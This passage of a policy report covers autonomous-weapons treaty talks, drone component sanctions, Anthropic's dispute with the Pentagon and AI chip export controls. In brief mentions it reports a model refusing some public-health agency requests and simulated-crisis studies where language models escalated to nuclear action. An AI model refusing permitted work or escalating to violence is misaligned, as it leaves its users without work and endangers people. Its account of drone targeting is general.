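The evidence also does not support "never". The United States endorsed voluntary principles in 2024 and refused them in 2026, though the technology and the rivalry with China had changed only gradually. The change of president probably explains much of the difference, and another president could reverse the policy. Even so, American governments of both parties have opposed a binding treaty since the talks began, and so has Russia.

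The two readings are partly about different questions. The consensus rule has so far kept the hundred or so willing states from agreeing a treaty among themselves, but they could do so by leaving the forum. The United States and Russia refuse to be bound for other reasons, and a new forum would not by itself change their minds.

### Ways round the veto

One way to start negotiations is through Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state or group of states propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the members for their views and, if a majority (at least 65) agrees, must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. Panama suggested considering this in September. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW members that had said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, one more than the minimum.

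Some of the 66 might be ready to negotiate with Russia and the United States but not against their wishes. Article 8 also requires a new protocol to be "adopted in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would certainly argue that it could therefore veto the final protocol too, so a majority could start such a conference but might not be able to adopt a protocol there.

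The General Assembly avoids this problem because it can set up negotiations by majority vote. It can also adopt a text that one or two states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the sale of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. If the expert group has a good draft by 2028 and a few countries block it, supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could also try taking it to the General Assembly. That possibility would give the next two years of talks some purpose even for governments that expect another veto. But supporters would need to keep the draft strong until then, and it lost most of its strong provisions in one week in September.

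A group of willing states could also negotiate a separate treaty, as a group led by Canada did for landmines. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, called for such a "parallel process" the weekend before the conference. The CCW's work on cluster munitions is a close precedent. In November 2007 its members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on the weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2007) told them that it was impossible to imagine a weaker negotiating mandate. Norway had already begun separate talks, which produced a ban in 2008. The CCW's negotiations failed in 2011.

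The weak 2026 mandate may harm the prospects for a separate treaty more than the 2007 mandate did, because no country has yet started a process outside the CCW. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them out of the CCW would create competing forums and deepen divisions. Governments that agree with South Africa can now say that the experts should have until 2028.

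A separate treaty would almost certainly begin without the United States, Russia, India and Israel. It would probably have fewer rich military powers than the Ottawa treaty banning landmines had. Britain, Japan and Turkey belong to the Ottawa treaty but reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The remaining states could write stricter rules than the CCW talks would ever produce, including a ban on weapons that target people. But as Singapore has objected, those rules would mostly bind countries that are not leading the development of autonomous weapons.

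The opponents' behaviour suggests that such a treaty would still matter to them. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead it argued until nearly dawn to remove the word "negotiate". The United States approached at least six governments about a non-binding report. Perhaps both were just using a veto because it was easy to use. But they may also have expected that a treaty they never signed would make their weapons harder to justify, especially to allies whose soldiers fight alongside theirs.

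## Withholding chips and software from autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons binds only the states that join it, but suppliers can refuse to sell parts to a state without its consent. Nuclear suppliers have delayed several bomb programmes this way, and governments and a company have recently tried something similar with the technology behind autonomous weapons. Since 2022 the United States, the European Union and their partners have tried to keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons, including drones, but Russia now makes far more drones than it did when the sanctions began. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon signed a deal with another AI company on the day it broke with Anthropic.

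### What a drone needs to find its own target

A drone that finds its own target repeats a short cycle. Its camera takes a picture, perhaps thirty times a second. A recognition model, a small neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks anything that looks like a tank or another object it has learned to recognise. The drone then steers towards the marked object. None of this requires a radio link, so the drone still works when an enemy jams the pilot's signal.

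A small recognition model needs about 10 billion operations for each picture. At thirty pictures a second, an hour of flight takes about 10¹⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1 took nearly four billion times as many. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that fits in one hand, went on sale for $249 in December 2024. It can in theory perform 67 trillion operations a second, more than two hundred times what the model needs. Students and companies use such boards in robots, and developers publish free recognition models for jobs like counting cars.

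Recognising a tank in a field is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender. So an army can build an autonomous drone long before it can build one that reliably obeys the laws of war, and both use much the same parts.

### Western parts in Russian drones

In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined several Iranian-made drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. It documented more than 500 components from over 70 manufacturers, with American companies making 82% of the components. Ukrainian intelligence took 52 parts out of a single Shahed-136, the long-range attack drone that Russia later began building itself, and attributed 40 of them to 13 American companies. Most were ordinary processors, voltage regulators and navigation chips of kinds also used in household appliances and cars.

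A company's chips can reach Russia or Iran without the company selling them there. Manufacturers sell huge quantities through distributors, who sell to smaller traders, and a trader in Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates can send the chips on to Russia. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei studied Russian customs records for large shipments of American chips in the ten months after the invasion and found that about three-quarters had come through Hong Kong or mainland China. When governments blacklisted a trader, its owners could register a new company within weeks. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had hidden its purchases of centrifuge parts similarly, but it needed specialised components from a limited number of workshops.

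The sanctions raised prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters charged Russia 87% more in 2024 than in 2021 for goods under Western export controls, while their prices for the same goods elsewhere rose by 9%. The evidence that the sanctions also lowered quality is weaker. In October 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that 40% of the chips arriving from China were defective, compared with 2% before the war. This was an industry estimate from a period when importers were rushing to find new sellers, so it may not apply to later years.

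The controls did not stop Russia from greatly increasing its drone output. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN that Russia was making more than 5,500 Shahed-type drones a month at a factory in Tatarstan. Each cost about $70,000, down from the roughly $200,000 Russia paid in 2022. Russia might have built more without the sanctions, but the sanctions did not cause a crippling shortage. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were only 10% below their level before the sanctions.

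Higher prices made so little difference partly because the computer is a small part of the drone's cost. If Russia pays 87% extra for a $249 computer, that adds $217, or about 0.3%, to the cost of a $70,000 drone. The same markup would matter more for a small drone that costs a few hundred dollars, but even that drone would be cheap compared with the vehicle it destroys.

Pressure on banks seems to have worked better than pressure on traders, at least for a time. In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks became much more cautious, and Chinese exports of the most sensitive goods to Russia fell sharply over the next few months. There are far fewer banks than chip traders, and a large bank has more to lose from sanctions than a trading company with one employee.

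Russia also turned to Chinese parts. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose components were almost all Chinese. Its computer was a Chinese board carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. That module, which ran the recognition software, was one of the few parts Russia still got from a Western designer, despite the sanctions.

China could probably restrict Russia's and Ukraine's drones more effectively than the West has restricted Russia's, because Chinese companies dominate the market for small drones and many of their parts. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects Chinese companies to make between 8 and 15 million drones this year. China has required export licences for some drones and components since September 2023, but both armies still rely on Chinese parts.

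### How much the drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Drones can carry out much of an attack without choosing the target. There is good evidence from Ukraine of the more limited kinds of autonomy, but much weaker evidence of drones that pick targets nobody has approved.

| What the drone does by itself | What a person still does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steers itself for the last part of its flight, from a few hundred metres to about a kilometre | Finds the target and locks the drone onto it | Wide use by both sides, with videos, recovered hardware and large orders |
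| Finds its way without satellite navigation by comparing the ground with stored images | Chooses the destination or target | Hardware recovered from drones |
| Coordinates with other drones, including when each one attacks | Sets the target area and approves the attack | The Ukrainian company Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that its software had done this more than 100 times |
| Searches for a target and attacks it without approval | Launches the drone | Claims by the Ukrainian developer Saker in 2023 about its own drones, and by Ukrainian intelligence in 2025 about the V2U |

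Under the definition usually used in this dispute, only the last row clearly describes an autonomous weapon. The V2U's computer is good evidence that the drone could search for targets, but not that it has killed anyone without human approval. Saker had a reason to make its product sound advanced, and Ukrainian intelligence had a reason to make Russia's drones sound alarming. Still, neither claim is far-fetched, because a drone that can follow a tank chosen by a person mostly needs new software to choose the tank itself.

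Armies have a strong reason to take that step. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures cover drones whose targets a person had already chosen, and they rely partly on people who develop the systems. But even half that improvement would help an army greatly. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

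The number of drones in the war is weak evidence of how autonomous they are. Ferguson writes that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and that its drones are increasingly AI-controlled, but he does not say in how many strikes the drone chose its own target. Human pilots still flew most small attack drones in 2025, and both armies had a way to avoid jamming without autonomy, which was to control drones through fibre-optic cables many kilometres long.

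### Anthropic's two exceptions

Unlike the sanctions on Russia, which were meant to keep parts from an enemy, Anthropic's restrictions were meant to limit how its own government used a product already in use. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Their contracts allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these exceptions as a danger at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

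That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic removed most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir, whose military software used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the raid. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, but that it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He feared that a guardrail could stop the software during the next raid and endanger American troops, and realised that the Pentagon had no alternative supplier.

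Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it.

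Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because they were unreliable. He thought frontier models made too many mistakes to select and attack targets by themselves, and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Even if his refusal had completely succeeded, it would therefore have delayed the use of Claude in such weapons without permanently ruling it out. His objection to using Claude for surveillance, however, was one of principle.

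Some evidence supports his doubts about reliability. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which researchers had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are several generations old, and running a country in a simulation is very different from guiding a drone, so the experiments show only that errors of judgment were a problem with earlier models.

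The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission if it needed an exception in an emergency. A general would understandably dislike that arrangement. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but thought a company could still decline to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe.

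The two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about what the Pentagon planned to do. DW reported that on the day Amodei refused, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But American policy allows such weapons after senior officials review them, so a promise in a contract would have removed an option the Pentagon had deliberately kept.

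### The blacklisting and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all business with Anthropic. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran within hours of the ban.

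The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It won in San Francisco, where Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law about sabotage. She noted that Michael had told Anthropic on 4 March that the two sides were "very close", just after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. The National Security Agency also reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

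Anthropic lost its challenge to the second designation in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while considering the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

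The evidence in Lin's court answers part of Katsas's worry. Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with a finished model that the company cannot see, change or switch off after delivery, so it could not have deliberately stopped an operation. A model might still refuse a request because of its training, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions, and officials tested each new model before using it. Testing should find most such refusals, though it might miss one that occurs only in an unusual situation.

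On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation keeps Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling has blocked the wider measures.

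Winning the lawsuits would not give Anthropic its two exceptions. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed. The lawsuits will decide how severely the government may punish a company for refusing, and that could affect whether other companies refuse.

### The companies that took Anthropic's place

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the blacklisting. Hiebert reports that OpenAI's head of national security defended the deal by arguing that the models would run in data centres and the Pentagon would reach them over a network, so nobody could build them directly into a weapon. But a model in a data centre could still select targets and send them to drones over a working link, or help engineers write the drones' software. The executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest a few days after the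 deal.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, with Oracle joining later that day. The Pentagon said the companies had accepted "any lawful use", the Miami Herald reported. Some of the companies' employees disagreed with how Anthropic had been treated, and OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

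Replacing Claude took some work. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the software that American forces use for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin the change, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September the job was about 90% complete, Michael told Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better and that Grok was faster. Michael had an interest in praising the replacements, but the switch does seem to have required effort without leaving the Pentagon short of AI.

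Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon learned from Anthropic's refusal that it should keep several suppliers, so the next company that refuses will have less influence than Anthropic had.

Google's history suggests that such refusals may not last either. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the programme that the current software grew out of, after thousands of employees protested. Other companies continued the work. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

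Anthropic's restrictions would have done little to limit cheap drones in any case. A drone that recognises tanks does not need Claude, and anyone can download a suitable recognition model. Frontier models are more useful for planning attacks, sorting intelligence and coordinating large numbers of weapons. Ferguson expects AI in large data centres to control enormous drone forces, which would give the companies that supply it more influence over autonomous warfare. But a refusal to supply it would work only if all the leading suppliers joined, and American companies cannot control what Chinese companies supply to the Chinese army.

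### What denial can still do

Small autonomous drones are in the "dead zone" of technologies that are both widespread and hard to tell from civilian ones, and withholding their chips and software has the same problems as inspecting them. A supplier cannot tell whether a $249 computer will steer a delivery robot or a bomb. Even a supplier that stops selling may not keep its products out of a war. The Chinese company DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones, which they or their supporters bought elsewhere. Ferguson doubts that anyone could fully control the components of AI weapons even if all the major powers tried. He has a stake in the question because he invests in Nvidia and several AI companies, but the drones recovered in Ukraine support his view.

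Denial can work much better when the seller provides a continuing service. In early 2026 Russia was fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so that pilots could control them over long distances. In February SpaceX and the Ukrainian government blocked unregistered terminals, and Russian units quickly began to lose their connections. SpaceX could do this because every terminal depends on its satellites. Anthropic had no such control over Claude on classified networks, but Michael feared that it might, and this was one of his reasons for blacklisting the company. Armies are unwilling to depend on a supplier that has enough control over its product to enforce restrictions on their use of it.

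Cutting off Starlink may also have made autonomy more attractive, since a drone that loses its link has more need to steer itself. Controls on parts generally have this weakness, because blocking one component encourages engineers to find a way round it.

Withholding ordinary components mostly makes weapons more expensive and slower to build. That can be worthwhile in a war, where a few months without enough navigation chips may save lives. It also ties up engineers, who have to redesign circuits and test unreliable parts. But these controls hinder an army that needs hundreds of thousands of chips more than a terrorist group that needs ten. Nuclear export controls work best against countries with little industry of their own, whereas a small group could buy the electronics for a few autonomous drones as easily as a school robotics club could. Controls on military explosives would probably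 hinder such a group more.

### Banning the use and leaving the parts alone

Supporters of a treaty can reply that it does not need to control the parts. The ban on chemical weapons allows industry to make phosgene for plastics, and the landmine treaty does not restrict the sale of wire or batteries. A treaty on autonomous weapons could leave recognition models and small computers on the market while forbidding armies from letting them choose human targets. Such a rule would depend mainly on orders, training and the fear of punishment or retaliation, which work inside an army no matter what its suppliers sell.

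Ferguson objects that a treaty would need universal compliance and that reliable verification is nearly impossible. But a ban can limit a weapon's use without universal compliance, as the ban on poison gas has done despite violations. His point about verification is stronger, because an army could change its drones' software in secret, and a rival that suspected this would have good reason to do the same.

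Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables make it somewhat easier for an army to give up drones that choose their own targets, because a human pilot can keep control despite jamming. But the cable limits their range, and each drone still needs a pilot, so an army with more drones than pilots would still want autonomous ones.

Tracing parts could also help enforce a ban on use. Investigators who take a wreck apart to identify its chips can also look for a radio receiver or a cable connection. If they find a computer for recognising targets but no means of receiving instructions, nobody could have approved the attack after launch. A state could evade this test by fitting receivers it never used, but it would still have to include the equipment for human control in every drone.

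## Export controls on advanced AI chips

Sanctions hardly limited Russia's drone production, because an ordinary small computer can steer a drone. Frontier models need much rarer hardware. A B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips, costs roughly $40,000, and a developer needs thousands of chips like it. These chips all depend on a few companies, none of them Chinese. Export controls ban the sale of listed goods to certain foreign buyers or require a license for it. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to keep the best AI chips and the machines that make them away from China.

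### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. Factories print the circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller circuits. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the processors for nearly all leading AI chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes simpler chips for which it has more competition, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

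AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that by the end of 2025 this memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips. The memory shares below come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* and add up to 101% because of rounding.

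| Step | Main suppliers | Their share | Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (United States) | 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity | Huawei and several smaller firms |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | None |
| Processors, and packaging them with memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of all contract chipmaking | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% | CXMT and XMC, both just starting |

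Most of these companies are outside the United States. American law applies to them because they rely on American tools and software, and the US government claims authority over some foreign goods made with either.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The US Commerce Department's first rule, in October 2022, scored each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Sellers needed a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992.

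Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its chips that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so the rule did not cover them. One was the H800, a version of the H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022. DeepSeek trained the model on which R1 is built with about 2,000 H800s, which had been legal to sell to China.

In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about exchanging data and added a limit on the score per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls would have applied. The score measures how fast a chip calculates, but running a finished model depends at least as much on how fast the chip reads its memory, and the H20 did that faster than the H100. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the United States required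 licences for them too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) calculates that these chips had only as much raw computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

A numerical cap on training might invite similar behaviour, because developers could look for ways to build a dangerous model that scored below it.

The United States announced restrictions on exports of high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 but gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. Huawei was still using up stockpiled memory in 2026.

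The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to help restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. In 2023 Japan began requiring licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's best older machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC, and expects no Chinese EUV machines in production before 2030. But Chinese companies could still buy many other tools. In 2024 they spent about $38 billion with the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, two-thirds more than in 2022.

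### Chips that America approved and China turned away

China retaliated by cutting off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to get those shipments moving again. The United States allowed H20 chip sales to China again in July 2025, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

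On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would also allow the H200. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. It scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and that the government began considering licences case by case in January. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

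Approvals led to few sales at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cites House committee records that cover December 2025 to May 2026 and describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped". ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives a much lower total of 272,000 approvals by May. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that a senior American official told Congress in July that very few H200s had arrived.

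By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it set up its own import licences and in August let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the three months to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

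*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. The two governments therefore restricted the same trade for opposite reasons, and neither was trying to limit what AI could do.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

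Chinese companies also get chips illegally. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports. Known cases range from a college student with six chips to employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was passing them on to China.

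Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, measuring computing power in H100-equivalents. The first method starts with the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents described in indictments and press reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators have probably found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This method gives a total of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining the two, Epoch estimates that China had received 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

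Almost 90% of the reported total comes from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres, but nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method of counting dealers. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

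Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them, and this was mostly legal. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and that some of the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

A new American rule targeting remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The investment bank Jefferies thinks it could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of revenue next year, so the American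 government has been willing to hurt one of the country's most valuable companies.

### No law yet on where chips are

An American seller may need a licence to export a chip, but as of mid-November 2026 the law did not require the chip to report its location after export. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add that requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) lists it among three chip bills that senators might add to the annual defence act.

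One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server whose position is known. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the server, because even light can travel no farther than that and back in the time. Mainland China is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there. A slower reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network may have caused the delay.

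The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that certain foreign companies that rent out its chips will have to run software that verifies each chip's identity and location, which the Commerce Department can then audit (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). This should help to find chips that go missing from a known customer, but it will do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to run the software.

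### How much computing China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Customs records suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide, or 14%.

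Huawei's output is the best measure of what China can do alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia, but the chips are so much weaker that their combined computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, and the rest would rely on Huawei's stockpile or on smuggling. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

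The gap between models is much smaller. Most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, while the best American models are closed. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. Both comparisons only approximate the gap between China and the United States, and both leave out models that companies have not released.

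China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its published models are less than a year behind. More efficient training and smuggled and rented American chips explain part of this. The chip shortage may limit how many people and companies can use China's models, and how many experiments its researchers can run, more than it limits the quality of its best model.

### Did the controls slow China or build up its industry?

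David Feith, who defends the controls in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. DeepSeek's experience supports him. Its engineers could not complete a training run for a new model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's staff, and went back to Nvidia.

Huang argues that the controls hand China's market to Chinese companies, and in April he called giving up that market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the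 Chinese memory maker, increased its share of the world's ordinary memory market from 4% to 10% in a year. Huawei's software could also improve faster because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to find and report the software's faults.

Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, but the growth is real, though the controls are only one cause of it. In 2015, seven years before the first rule on AI chips, China announced that it aimed to make more of its own chips. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China wants to build every layer of AI itself, from chips to applications. Without the controls, the Chinese government would still have subsidised Huawei, but it would have had more trouble persuading Chinese companies to choose Huawei's chips over Nvidia's.

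The two sides mostly measure different effects of the controls, which have probably left China with less computing power now but a stronger chip industry later. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data centre revenue. If China had kept up its share of those purchases, it would now have at least twice its present share of the world's AI compute. This estimate is rough because American companies have increased their spending so much that China's share might have fallen anyway. A Chinese recovery also looks some way off. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

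### Denying a rival what you keep

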